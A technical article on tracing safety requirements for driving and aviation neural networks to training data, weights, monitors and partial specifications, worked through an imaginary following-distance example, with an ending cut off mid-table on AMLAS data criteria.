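# Tracing safety requirements to the training data, weights and code of neural networks

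## Trace links, and why a neural network breaks them

Requirements traceability is the practice, in software and systems engineering, of recording which parts of a product fulfil each requirement and which tests confirm it. Each recorded connection between two development artefacts is called a trace link. An artefact is anything that developers deliver or keep with the software, such as a requirements document, a source file or a test result. Companies that build aircraft, spacecraft and cars maintain trace links because the people who approve their software expect to see them. This expectation comes from DO-178C in aviation, the guidance American and European authorities use to assess airborne software, and from ISO 26262 in the car industry, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles.

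A neural network fits badly into this practice. It is a program whose behaviour depends on its trained weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure sets automatically from examples. A network may keep a car at a proper distance from the car in front, but no engineer can point to the line of code that does it. A safety engineer tracing the requirement "keep a minimum distance to the car in front" must therefore first choose a trace target, the artefact at which the link from the requirement ends. A network has several candidates, most of them much less satisfying than a line of code.

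### What a trace link is for

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a typical trace link as a comment above a function that gives the identifier of a requirement, which an engineer has looked up and typed in by hand. The comment proves nothing, but to write it the engineer had to look at the requirement and the code and think about whether one justifies the other. Aravantinos and Diehl regard links as a pragmatic substitute for the full argument one would like to have.

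Besides justifying each piece of code, trace links expose two kinds of mistake. If no code links back to a requirement, somebody probably forgot to implement it. Code that links to no requirement is superfluous at best, and at worst it adds a function that nobody wanted.

Both checks need links that people can follow in either direction. NASA's rule on bidirectional traceability, *SWE-052*, requires project managers of class A to C software to link software requirements to higher-level requirements, hazards, design components, tests and known defects. They must also link the design components to the code. If a trace finds an "orphan", such as a design element without a parent requirement, the project team and the assurance staff must discuss whether the product needs it, and the missing requirement is added if it does. Aviation is stricter. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification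 Completeness* that under DO-178C, code without an upstream requirement is a certification finding even when it works correctly.

Links also seem to help developers. Patrick Mäder summarised a controlled experiment in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, a workshop proceedings edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017). The 71 subjects worked on real programming tasks from two existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The experiment used ordinary code, where a link leads to something a person can read.

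### The chain in ordinary code

UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping systems, contains a real following-distance rule. Its paragraph 5.2.3.3, in the text that the legal research site Lexploria reproduces, requires a moving car to adjust its speed so that the distance to a vehicle ahead in the same lane is never below a minimum:

minimum distance (m) = present speed (m/s) × minimum time gap (s)

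A table in the regulation gives the time gap for each speed. If another driver cuts in and the car temporarily can't keep the distance, it must restore the distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly except in an emergency.

DO-178C places two layers between a rule of this kind and the code. A high-level requirement states what the software must do, without saying how. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it without further information. Developers settle the software architecture at the same time, because they must decide what the parts are before they can write detailed requirements for them. How much of this a project must show depends on its design assurance level, which runs from A (failure would be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs, for the US Federal Aviation Administration,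 the argument implicit in DO-178C. In this reconstruction, low-level requirements appear only at Levels C, B and A, and "Trace Data" is a separate item of evidence.

Here is the whole chain for a small imaginary project, with invented identifiers and numbers.

| Artefact | Content | Links up to |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-1 | A moving car keeps at least the minimum following distance to the vehicle ahead. | UN Regulation 157 |
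| High-level requirement HLR-1 | When the measured gap is below the minimum for the present speed, the software commands gentle braking. | SYS-1 |
| Low-level requirement LLR-1 | `min_gap` returns the speed in m/s times the time gap that the table gives for that speed. | HLR-1 |
| Low-level requirement LLR-2 | If the gap is below `min_gap`, `limit_accel` returns the requested acceleration or −1.0 m/s², whichever is lower. Otherwise it returns the request unchanged. | HLR-1 |
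| Test 1 | Speed 16 m/s, time gap 1.5 s: `min_gap` returns 24 m. | LLR-1 |
| Test 2 | Speed 16 m/s, request +0.5 m/s²: a gap of 23.9 m gives −1.0, a gap of 24.0 m gives +0.5. | LLR-2 |

The code carries its links as comments:

```
# [LLR-1]
def min_gap(speed):
    return speed * time_gap(speed)

# [LLR-2]
def limit_accel(request, speed, gap):
    if gap < min_gap(speed):
        return min(request, -1.0)
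    return request
```

If a programmer deletes the second function, the trace links show that LLR-2 has no code. They also show when a function has no requirement, such as a third one added to shorten the gap for drivers in a hurry. An assessor can compare the code with the two low-level requirements and agree that they match.

The same comparison runs at every distance, so testing one value just below the threshold and one just above it covers nearly everything that could go wrong with it. The company comma, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, explains in its 2026 release notes for *openpilot 0.11* that the software's hand-written safety checks are threshold comparisons, so tests around the boundaries are enough. Dropping the exhaustive tests cut safety test time by 31%, according to the notes.

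Even a perfect chain of trace links doesn't by itself show that a system is safe. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C infers safety from correctness, and that the inference holds only because a separate safety process checks the requirements. If the time gaps in the table are too short, the car will follow too closely even if every link is correct.

### What a network consists of

Now suppose a network does the whole job, computing an acceleration from camera images and the current speed. Aravantinos and Diehl list what developers produce while building such a network.

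Developers collect a raw dataset, here some thousands of hours of driving video, and label each input with the output they want, such as the acceleration the human driver chose at that moment. They hold back part of the labelled data for testing. They design an architecture, the sequence of layered operations that turns an input into an output, but leave its weights to be set by training. They write a loss function, which returns a number measuring how wrong an output is. They also choose many other things that influence the result, such as the size of the training steps, the random seeds and the versions of software and hardware. Aravantinos and Diehl call these choices and the loss function the learning configuration, which they define as the minimum that, together with the training data and the architecture, uniquely determines the trained network. In practice, developers tend to leave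 it scattered over several files.

Training turns these ingredients into weights. Write f(x, w) for the network's output on input x with weights w, and y for the label. With squared error as the loss, the average over N examples is

L(w) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)²

The weights usually start at random values. The training software works out, for each weight, in which direction a small change would lower L, and then moves all the weights a small step that way:

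w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which is set in the learning configuration. The software repeats the step many times, usually on a small batch of examples each time. Developers then measure the result, change the architecture or the configuration, and train again until they are satisfied. The car receives the final weights and the inference code, an ordinary program that runs the architecture's operations using those weights. The dataset, labels and loss function stay at the company.

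The minimum following distance appears nowhere in this procedure. If the drivers in the recordings kept a time gap of one second, at 16 m/s they drove 16 m behind the car ahead, and training pushes the network towards that distance regardless of the required minimum. The inference code does not reveal this, because it is identical for a network that keeps 16 m and one that keeps 24 m.

### Where the chain breaks

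Aravantinos and Diehl argue that once a network implements a high-level requirement, there are generally no low-level requirements beneath it to trace to. If engineers could divide the task into components and write a detailed requirement for each, they could program the components by hand and would not need the network. People turn to networks where attempts at such a decomposition have failed. Computer vision is the standard case, since networks outperformed decades of hand-engineered image processing by arriving at better decompositions. Nobody can write down, in the detail a programmer needs, what makes a patch of pixels the rear of a lorry in the rain. The obstacle lies in the task, so a more readable kind of network would not remove it.

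This argument is convincing for perception but weaker for following distance, where the rule is a single multiplication. When comma introduced an Experimental mode in *openpilot 0.9.0*, a network chose the car's speed, but a separate policy still kept the usual distance from the car in front. In August 2025, with *openpilot 0.10*, comma removed the carefully tuned planning software for speed control from Experimental mode, both in the car and in training. The more conservative Chill mode "still relies on a classical lead policy", which comma plans to replace too. By version 0.11, the network that drives in Experimental mode learns by imitating actions suggested by a second network, a driving simulator that comma trained on 2.5 million minutes of video. Explicit detection of the car ahead remains in that mode only as a fallback. So for a time, openpilot contained two versions of following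 behaviour, only one of which had code that a requirement could be traced to. The engineers gave up this decomposition because they expected the learned version to drive better, and an assessor could fairly ask them to restore it.

Keeping the rule in code does not remove the problem, though, because `limit_accel` needs a value for `gap`. If a network estimates `gap` from a camera image, the chain breaks one step earlier, at "measure the distance to the car in front", and Aravantinos and Diehl's argument applies in full to that step.

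The weights also offer no place to attach a link. One line of code implements LLR-1, and a programmer can change that line without touching its neighbours. In a network, most weights help compute most outputs, and each training step adjusts them together to suit whatever examples have come up, such as a lorry cutting in, a red light or an empty road. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) puts the size of a state-of-the-art network at hundreds of millions of weights, and concludes that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, both of which ISO 26262 prescribes, do not apply to it.

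Developers could still have the training software record which examples most influenced each weight. Aravantinos and Diehl reject this idea because, in 2018, nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer who followed such a link would understand neither end of it. Searching for orphans also fails, because an unwanted behaviour, such as driving too close to motorcycles, would sit in the same weights as the wanted behaviour, and no weight would stand out as lacking a requirement.

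A failed test also means something different for a network. When a test of the coded rule fails, the code has a bug, and developers fix it until every test passes. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that nobody can expect a network to pass every test, because people use networks for tasks that no known program performs perfectly. Zietsman similarly quotes the European aviation regulator EASA as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

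Zietsman attributes this partly to outputs that vary from run to run, but this confuses whether a test is repeatable with whether its result holds for other cases. Some systems, such as chatbots, draw their outputs at random. A driving network with fixed weights and no random draw gives the same acceleration for the same image, apart from small rounding differences, so a test of it is repeatable. But a pass at 23.9 m on a dry road does not guarantee a pass at 23.8 m, or in the same scene under a low sun, because the network has no single comparison that decides all these cases. The evidence is therefore a rate. If the car keeps its distance in 9,990 of 10,000 test scenes, it has broken the rule ten times, and somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable and whether the 10,000 scenes resemble the roads on which the car will drive.

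### The question of 2017 and the answer of 2018

Aerospace engineers had faced parts of this problem before deep learning. A NASA-sponsored book from 2006, which Borg and colleagues summarise, recommended that configuration management track training data, network architecture and learning algorithms. Discussion of where trace links should end in a deep network began in 2017 with a two-page abstract by Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán in the proceedings of Antoniol and colleagues.

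Borg, Englund and Durán give the example of a car that must stop for crossing pedestrians. That requirement links to an image-recognition network, and they asked whether the link must point to specific parts of the network or should lead to specific training examples, such as a million images of crossing pedestrians. They left the question open but named three places where a link might end: a "safety cage" around the opaque network, a human-interpretable model of the network, or the training examples. A safety cage is a type of monitor, which is conventional software that checks or limits a network while it runs. The version that Borg and colleagues favoured in 2019 watches the input and hands control to software without machine learning when the input looks unlike the training data.

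In a 2017 survey by Borg and colleagues, 29 of 49 practitioners reported that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning, and ten thought their organisations were well prepared. Verifiable low-level requirements emerged as one of the greatest challenges in the accompanying workshops. *Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019) then added three possible endpoints for trace links: the code that calls a machine-learning library, the network's architecture and its weights. Borg suspected that assessors might want links to several endpoints at once, since safety evidence tends to aim for exhaustiveness.

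Aravantinos and Diehl gave an early and detailed answer in December 2018. They start from DO-178C, which defines low-level requirements and software architecture as containing what a programmer needs to write the code. Training software produces a neural network from the training dataset, the network architecture and the learning configuration, so these three replace the low-level requirements and software architecture. The source code consists of the inference code and the weights. Held-out data replace the high-level tests, and there are no low-level tests because the requirements they would check no longer exist.

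This substitution has some merit. In openpilot 0.10, comma made its network better at detecting stopped cars by changing a filter on the training data. The old filter ignored 78% of low-speed frames when training the relevant output, and the new one ignores 52%. An engineer who wants to know why the car now reacts earlier to a stationary vehicle will find the reason in that filter, not in the code that runs in the car.

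The substitution satisfies the definition but loses much of its purpose. LLR-1 is a sentence that an assessor can compare with the requirement above it and the code below it. A million driving images are enough to produce the weights, but nobody can tell from the images what distance the car will keep. Aravantinos and Diehl try to reduce this problem with two additional artefacts: a domain coverage model, which divides the operating conditions into parts so that developers can justify individual images, and a record of the developers' trial and error.

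The SAFECOMP 2019 conference rejected the paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer objected that linking data to requirements in this way gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil them. The objection is correct, but the comment `[LLR-1]` also gives no confidence until somebody reads the function below it, and a network has no such function to read. The proposal also assumes a fixed, labelled dataset, whereas carmakers collect data continuously, and in openpilot 0.11 another network supplies the actions to imitate.

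Borg's later paper, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), presents a complete safety case (a documented argument for why a system is safe) for a network that triggers emergency braking for pedestrians. The source code, training data and safety evidence are all public.

For the following-distance requirement, the candidate trace targets are:

- the training data, that is, recordings and labels that show cars keeping the required distance
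- the architecture and the learning configuration, for instance a term in the loss function that penalises short gaps
- the trained weights, either as a whole, with test results or proofs about their behaviour, or some part of them that engineers can identify
- a surrogate model, a simpler and readable model that engineers build to imitate the network
- conventional code around the network, above all a monitor that enforces the minimum gap, as `limit_accel` would if it received the network's acceleration as its request

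## Writing the requirement so that it can be traced

SYS-1, the system requirement of the imaginary project, requires a moving car to keep at least the minimum following distance. UN Regulation 157, which is supposed to supply the number, does so only up to 60 km/h, where the table of time gaps published by UNECE (the UN commission behind the regulation) ends with 1.6 seconds or 26.7 m for a car. At higher speeds, such as on a motorway, the car must keep whatever minimum applies in the country it is driving in, which need not be a number. Drivers in Austria must stay far enough back to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, according to *Safety distance*, a page on the government site oesterreich.gv.at. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is equally vague, so Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, had to work out a distance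 before a computer could check it.

A trace link from a requirement worded this way is little use, because a reviewer at the other end can't tell whether 40 m meets the requirement.

### Choosing the distance

Several numbers could serve as the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead for a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Austrian drivers risk a recorded offence when the gap is under 0.4 seconds (12 m at this speed). The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* recommends that British drivers leave at least two seconds (60 m) on fast roads, at least double that on wet roads, and up to ten times as long on ice.

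These figures come without an argument that no crash will follow. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive a distance from an explicit worst case, in a model they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The front car suddenly brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be long enough for both cars to stop without touching:

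d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car, in m/s.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car, in seconds.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time, in m/s².
- b_own is the least the rear car will brake after that.
- b_lead is the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while it responds, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is also available to the rear car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

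With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the front car:

d_min = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 m

This is 43 m more than under the two-second rule, but the difference depends on one assumption. If the project assumes that its own car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the formula gives 60 m. If it assumes that the front car can stop instantly, the formula gives 159 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such extreme assumptions would stop traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the values, since the values determine what road users may expect of each other.

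For now the manufacturer will probably have to defend the rule and values it chooses. UN News (2026) reports that the new UN rules for automated driving systems require audited safety management over a system's whole life. A session report on the drafts, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, describes them as relying more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service. The project should therefore record its choice of rule as an artefact with its own identifier, say DEC-1, containing the formula, the values, the conditions in which they hold and the reasons for choosing them. Without DEC-1, an assessor who finds "103" in a test can't tell where it came from, and an engineer who changes the brakes can't tell which tests to change.

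A requirement that borrows a formula must also meet the conditions of its proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the rear car never hits the front car, provided the rear car responds properly once the gap is too short. After the response time, it must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is long enough again or it has stopped. The function `limit_accel` in the imaginary project commands only −1.0 m/s². If an engineer put the new formula into `min_gap` and left `limit_accel` alone, the distance would be longer but the proof would not apply. Since UN Regulation 157 allows harsh braking only in an emergency, DEC-1 must also state which shortfalls count as emergencies.

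Nor does the formula replace the regulation at low speeds. At 60 km/h behind a car that is pulling away at 30 m/s, it asks for just 5 m, where the regulation's table still asks for 26.7 m. After these repairs the system requirement has two parts:

- **SYS-1:** On dry roads, unless another driver has just shortened it, the gap to the vehicle ahead in the same lane is at least d_min (see DEC-1) or the legal minimum, whichever is longer.
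- **SYS-2:** When the gap is below d_min, the car accelerates by no more than 2 m/s² for at most 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is long enough or the car has stopped.

### Perception, planning or a single network

SYS-1 is about the real gap on the road, which no component of the car can access directly. In a conventional design, a perception component estimates the gap and a planning component chooses an acceleration. Each component needs a requirement written in terms of its own inputs and outputs.

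The direction of a perception error matters. If the network takes a gap of 90 m for 110 m, the car will drive too close, while the opposite error makes it brake unnecessarily. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* addresses the same problem in emergency braking for pedestrians by splitting the system requirement in two. The recognition network must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement is narrower than the hazard it came from, because a needless emergency stop is just as dangerous when it is caused by a shadow that does resemble the training data.

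The choice of rule also determines what perception must estimate. A two-second rule needs only the gap and the car's own speed. The RSS formula also needs the front car's speed. At 30 m/s, overestimating that speed by 1 m/s shortens the computed distance by about 4 m. Suppose the project allows this error and a 5 m overestimate of the gap. Planning must then add 9 m to the computed distance, so the car starts to respond at 112 m instead of 103 m.

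| Component | Requirement | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | PER-1: For a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the estimated gap exceeds the true gap by at most 5 m, and the estimated speed exceeds the true speed by at most 1 m/s. | Estimates compared with a more exact sensor |
| Planning, as code or as a network | PLAN-1: When the estimated gap is below d_min + 9 m, the commanded acceleration follows SYS-2. | Commands for chosen gaps and speeds, without a camera |
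| Single end-to-end network | E2E-1: When the car drives behind other vehicles, its motion fulfils SYS-1 and SYS-2. | The motion of the car over whole drives |

E2E-1 is hardly more than a copy of the system requirement. An end-to-end network receives images and returns an acceleration, so developers have no estimated gap to write a requirement about. They also can't judge a single output on its own, since SYS-2 allows some acceleration in the first second and none after that.

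Recorded video is of limited help here. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can check sensing on recorded data, but not planning, because other drivers respond to what the car does. If the car had braked earlier, the next images would have been different. And when a car with an end-to-end network follows at 80 m, nobody can tell whether it estimated the distance wrongly or estimated it correctly and still drove too close. In the divided design, a log of the estimated gaps would show which happened. RSS doesn't depend on how a car works inside, so assessors can still apply it to an end-to-end network from outside. They would learn how often the car breaks the rule, but would have little guidance on where to look for the cause.

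### Requirements that cover part of the behaviour

PER-1 still contains terms that nobody can define completely, especially "a vehicle ahead". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) adapts the requirements in the software part of ISO 26262 to machine learning. It covers only networks used as single components and excludes end-to-end driving.

They would first require developers to program any safety requirement that can be specified completely, rather than train a network for it. PLAN-1 would therefore move from networks to code, because it is a comparison of numbers. Sometimes developers can also make a requirement stricter until they can specify it completely. They cannot do so for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can for "detect obstacles within 10 metres", since radar or lidar with ordinary signal processing can do it. The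 following car could likewise keep its distance from every obstacle ahead, though it would then brake for some that are not vehicles.

For whatever remains, Salay and Czarnecki ask for the strongest partial specification that developers can write, together with requirements on the data. A partial specification S consists of a precondition, the situation in which it applies, and a postcondition, which the output must then satisfy. For a component that computes F(I) from an input I:

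for every input I: if I satisfies pre_S, then (I, F(I)) satisfies post_S

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one allows one or more. Salay and Czarnecki see a partial specification's main value for safety in its coverage of every input that meets the precondition, including inputs that no dataset contains.

When developers of a yes-or-no classification network can't state a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, they can often state one that is only sufficient or only necessary. Salay and Czarnecki's example of a sufficient condition for "pedestrian" is an upright figure with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, properly connected. This condition isn't necessary, because someone in a wheelchair is also a pedestrian. Being under eight feet tall is necessary but far from sufficient.

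A partial specification can also describe how the output should respond to a change in the input. Changing the front car in a simulated image from blue to red should leave the estimated gap the same (an invariant), and moving the car 10 m further away should raise the estimate by 10 m (an equivariant). Both requirements can be written as F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)), where F is the network, I is the image, g is the change to the input and g′ is the matching change to the output.

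Developers can use one such sentence to check training data, choose an architecture, add a term to the loss function, test the trained network and set up a monitor that enforces the requirement on the road. Salay and Czarnecki list these uses without discussing trace links, but the uses match most of a network's possible trace targets, so a requirement in this form can be linked to several of them.

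The requirement is still weak, however. A network that overestimates every gap by 20 m satisfies both the colour rule and the 10 m rule, and a car that relies on it will follow at 83 m instead of 103 m. SYS-1 has a similar weakness, since a parked car satisfies it. Conditions of this kind can prove a network wrong but not right. Salay and Czarnecki describe another difficulty, which they call the grounding problem. If "pedestrian" is defined in terms of legs and arms, those terms need definitions too, and nobody can define a leg in pixels. The gap in PER-1 doesn't have this problem, because a lidar can measure it. "Vehicle" and "same lane" do, and in practice their meaning will depend on the people who label the data.

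### From a failure rate to a recall figure

A perception network will sometimes break PER-1, so the requirement must state how often it may do so. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) illustrates this with the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". Developers need to add the distance, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

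In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York attempt the whole derivation for a car that centres itself in its lane on a US highway at a constant 31 m/s. A network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's position, and a controller steers.

| Level | Requirement |
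|---|---|
| System | The car stays inside the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. |
| Perception | The error in lateral position may stay above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row. The probability of a longer run is limited to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The tracker extrapolates from old detections for at most 0.94 s. |
| Network as a component | Limits apply to position errors, false detections and missed markings, and fewer than 94 frames in a row may pass without a detection. |
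| Trained model | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995. The average squared position error is below "0.66 m". |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. The 94 frames correspond to 0.94 s, which implies a rate of 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last about 1.4 s, and the car travels 44 m in that time.

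The case study has two features worth copying. Every link between levels has a reference to the paragraph that justifies it. Shahbeigi and colleagues also attach each model requirement to named parts of the operational design domain, such as sun or rain, and add parts until they cover the whole domain. An assessor can then ask for the recall in rain and object if nobody has measured it.

Including the justifications also lets an assessor check them, and the one for the step from the component to the model is weak. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. An hour contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each is allowed that probability of failure, the total is roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 300 times the limit for perception.

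To get from 143 bad frames to one, they assume that errors persist, with a growth factor of 1.05 per frame, and arrive at an error rate of at most 0.027, that is, an accuracy of 0.973. The same figure comes out if the probability of an error rises by 5% with every frame and one multiplies the 143 values together. From the 76th frame on, however, those values are greater than 1, which a probability cannot be. The allowed error rate depends heavily on what one assumes here:

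| Assumption about successive frames | Error rate that keeps 143 bad frames in a row below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.86 |
| The probability grows by 5% per frame, up to 1 | 0.24 |
| The probability grows by 5% per frame without a cap | 0.027 |
| An error, once it occurs, lasts for all 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Shahbeigi and colleagues' limit for frames without a detection is 0.798, which is what independent frames would give for a run of 94. Their derivation therefore appears to rest on two incompatible assumptions. They do acknowledge that, as in the last row of the table, a failure is certain to persist when a particular input reliably causes it, and that developers must remove such a failure however accurate the network is.

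The published requirement is 0.889, which allows four times as many errors as 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that they balanced the stricter figure against safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation. That may be reasonable, but 0.889 then depends on those safeguards and needs trace links to them. Otherwise, somebody could remove a safeguard without learning that the accuracy requirement had become too lax.

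The accuracy threshold is also redundant, because any model that meets the recall and precision thresholds has an accuracy above 0.905. If nearly every frame contains lane markings, as is likely on a highway, such a model may still be wrong about 9% of the time, well above the 0.027 (2.7%) from which the thresholds were derived.

The requirement on position error is more plainly wrong, because it limits an average squared error, which is in square metres, to 0.66 m. If the limit is read as 0.66 m², a network that is 0.8 m off in every frame would meet the requirement, because 0.8² is 0.64. Correcting the unit would not be enough, since a limit on the average doesn't limit the worst case. If the error is 2 m in 150 consecutive frames and 0.1 m in the other 9,850, the average squared error is about 0.07 m². That is far below the limit, even though the perception requirement forbids such a run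 of large errors. A better model requirement would keep the original terms and allow no run of more than 143 frames with an error above 0.66 m.

### Independent images and repeated misses

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does a similar calculation for aviation at NASA's Ames Research Center, with every step in the open. The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, a fairly mild limit because the pilots are looking out for signs as well. A network examines 12 images of each sign, and conventional software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and images are independent:

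P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

The failure probability reaches its limit at p = 0.124. Pai chooses p = 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The requirement is then a recall of at least 0.9, which anyone who trains networks will understand.

Pai concedes that consecutive images from a moving aircraft are not independent, but says that the assumption of independence only helps to set the requirement, and that developers must verify the result with realistic image sequences. This verification matters because a network could find nine signs out of ten in all 12 images and miss the tenth, perhaps a faded one, in all 12. Its recall would be 0.9, but it would miss a tenth of all signs, which is 500 times the limit. The requirement on complete sequences, which Pai keeps alongside the recall figure, protects the aircraft against such a network.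 Recall is a useful target during training, but an assessor should not accept it as proof that the system meets its limit.

The same goes for following distance. A single bad estimate hardly matters, because the car responds to the next one, whereas a long run of them can cause a crash. So PER-1 should limit the length of a run, and the RSS formula already contains a time to derive it from. Of the response time of 1 s, suppose that planning and brakes use half. Perception has the other 0.5 s, which is 10 frames from a camera that takes 20 a second. The revised requirement, again with invented numbers, is:

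- **PER-1:** On dry roads in daylight, for a vehicle up to 150 m ahead in the same lane, the estimated gap is more than 5 m too long, or the estimated speed more than 1 m/s too high, for at most 10 frames in a row. The probability of a longer run stays within perception's share of the system's hourly failure limit.

PER-1 now links up to DEC-1, through the response time, as well as to SYS-1. If the manufacturer fits a cheaper camera that takes 10 frames a second, an engineer who follows the link to DEC-1 will find that the limit must drop from ten frames to five.

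## Linking the requirement to training data

PER-1 is linked to the requirements above it but to nothing below it. Since no function in a network implements PER-1, the obvious next link is to the training data.

### From "urban" to roundabouts

Aravantinos and Diehl consider the requirement that a function recognise obstacles in an urban context. If the car will only drive in towns, developers collect only pictures of towns and link every picture to this requirement. The links are all correct, but a reviewer can't use them to find out why the dataset needs a particular picture or whether it contains any roundabouts.

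Aravantinos and Diehl put a domain coverage model between the requirement and the dataset. It divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture links to the part it shows, and each part links to the requirement. Listing the parts also reveals disagreements, such as whether a motorway inside the city limits is urban. Complex labels need to be divided up in the same way. If a network must report where pedestrians are, the data have to cover the possible positions as well as the possible streets.

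One of the paper's anonymous reviewers complained that the idea gets only half a page and looks much like a description of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Later projects do start from the operational design domain, and they roughly follow this procedure:

1. Safety engineers turn the operational design domain into data requirements, which state what the dataset must contain, such as images taken in rain.
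2. Developers tag every example with the conditions it shows.
3. A tool builds a matrix of examples against data requirements and counts the examples for each condition and combination of conditions.
4. Engineers look for cells that are empty or overfull.
5. Developers collect or generate what is missing and split the overfull cells. Then they repeat the procedure.

Step 4 takes judgement. Aravantinos and Diehl regard too many examples in one part as a sign that the part is too coarse, and too few as a sign that it is too fine, but they don't set either threshold. They allow engineers to redraw the parts after seeing the data. This works well for parts with too many examples but is risky for parts with very few. If a dataset has three images of a vehicle standing in the car's lane, for example, merging "standing vehicle" with "slow vehicle" would fill the part but hide the hazard.

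### Four images or 1,296

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, apply the procedure to an aircraft system that finds and classifies airport signs in camera images. Their data requirements cover six conditions:

| Condition | Values the images must include |
|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
| Weather | fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
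| Distance to the sign | 10–12 m, 12–14 m, 14–16 m |
| Camera height | 1.0–1.3 m, 1.3–1.6 m, 1.6–1.9 m |
| Lateral offset from the sign | 0–0.7 m, 0.7–1.4 m, 1.4–2 m |

Developers tag the image files while preparing the data. A tool called DataTrace fetches the written requirements from the project's requirements database and stores two-way links between the requirements and the files. It then generates a matrix of images against requirements and a chart showing how fully and evenly the images cover the requirements. Reviewers sample the matrix and check, for example, whether an image tagged "fog" meets the fog requirement.

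The data requirements list 20 values individually. No condition has more than four values, so four images can cover all 20 and leave no gaps in the chart. But there are 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations of values, and even a large dataset with no gaps in the chart could include fog only in morning images.

One of the system's two networks learned from a dataset that Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel generated with a flight simulator for *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. The dataset has 500 images, which can cover at most 39% of the combinations. The 275 used for training can cover at most 21%.

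Nobody should demand all 1,296 combinations. Snow in San Diego accounts for 108 of them, and an engineer can rule those out in one sentence. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, which here takes at least 16 images, because four weathers and four times of day make 16 pairs. Calculating this minimum is a useful check on a claim of coverage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports pairwise coverage for 25 simulated tests of its pedestrian braking system, SMIRK, but full pairwise coverage would take at least 30 tests, because its six pedestrian figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs. For example, none of the 25 tests has the child walking straight towards the car.

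DataTrace's chart can also be full when the data requirements don't match the system requirements. The system requirements, which Dmitriev and colleagues kept from the earlier study, include recognising signs up to 75 m away, but the data requirements stop at 16 m. DataTrace compares images with the data requirements, so its chart can't show this gap. The 75 m figure was arbitrary and meant for a demonstration, but in a real project an assessor should compare the two sets of requirements before looking at the chart.

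### AMLAS criteria and SMIRK's data

SMIRK's developers followed a published method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires them to consider four properties of the data:

| Criterion | Question | Example from SMIRK | How the developers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the product's sensors and surroundings? | The camera sits where it will sit on the car. | Code review of the scripts that generate the images, and a manual sample |
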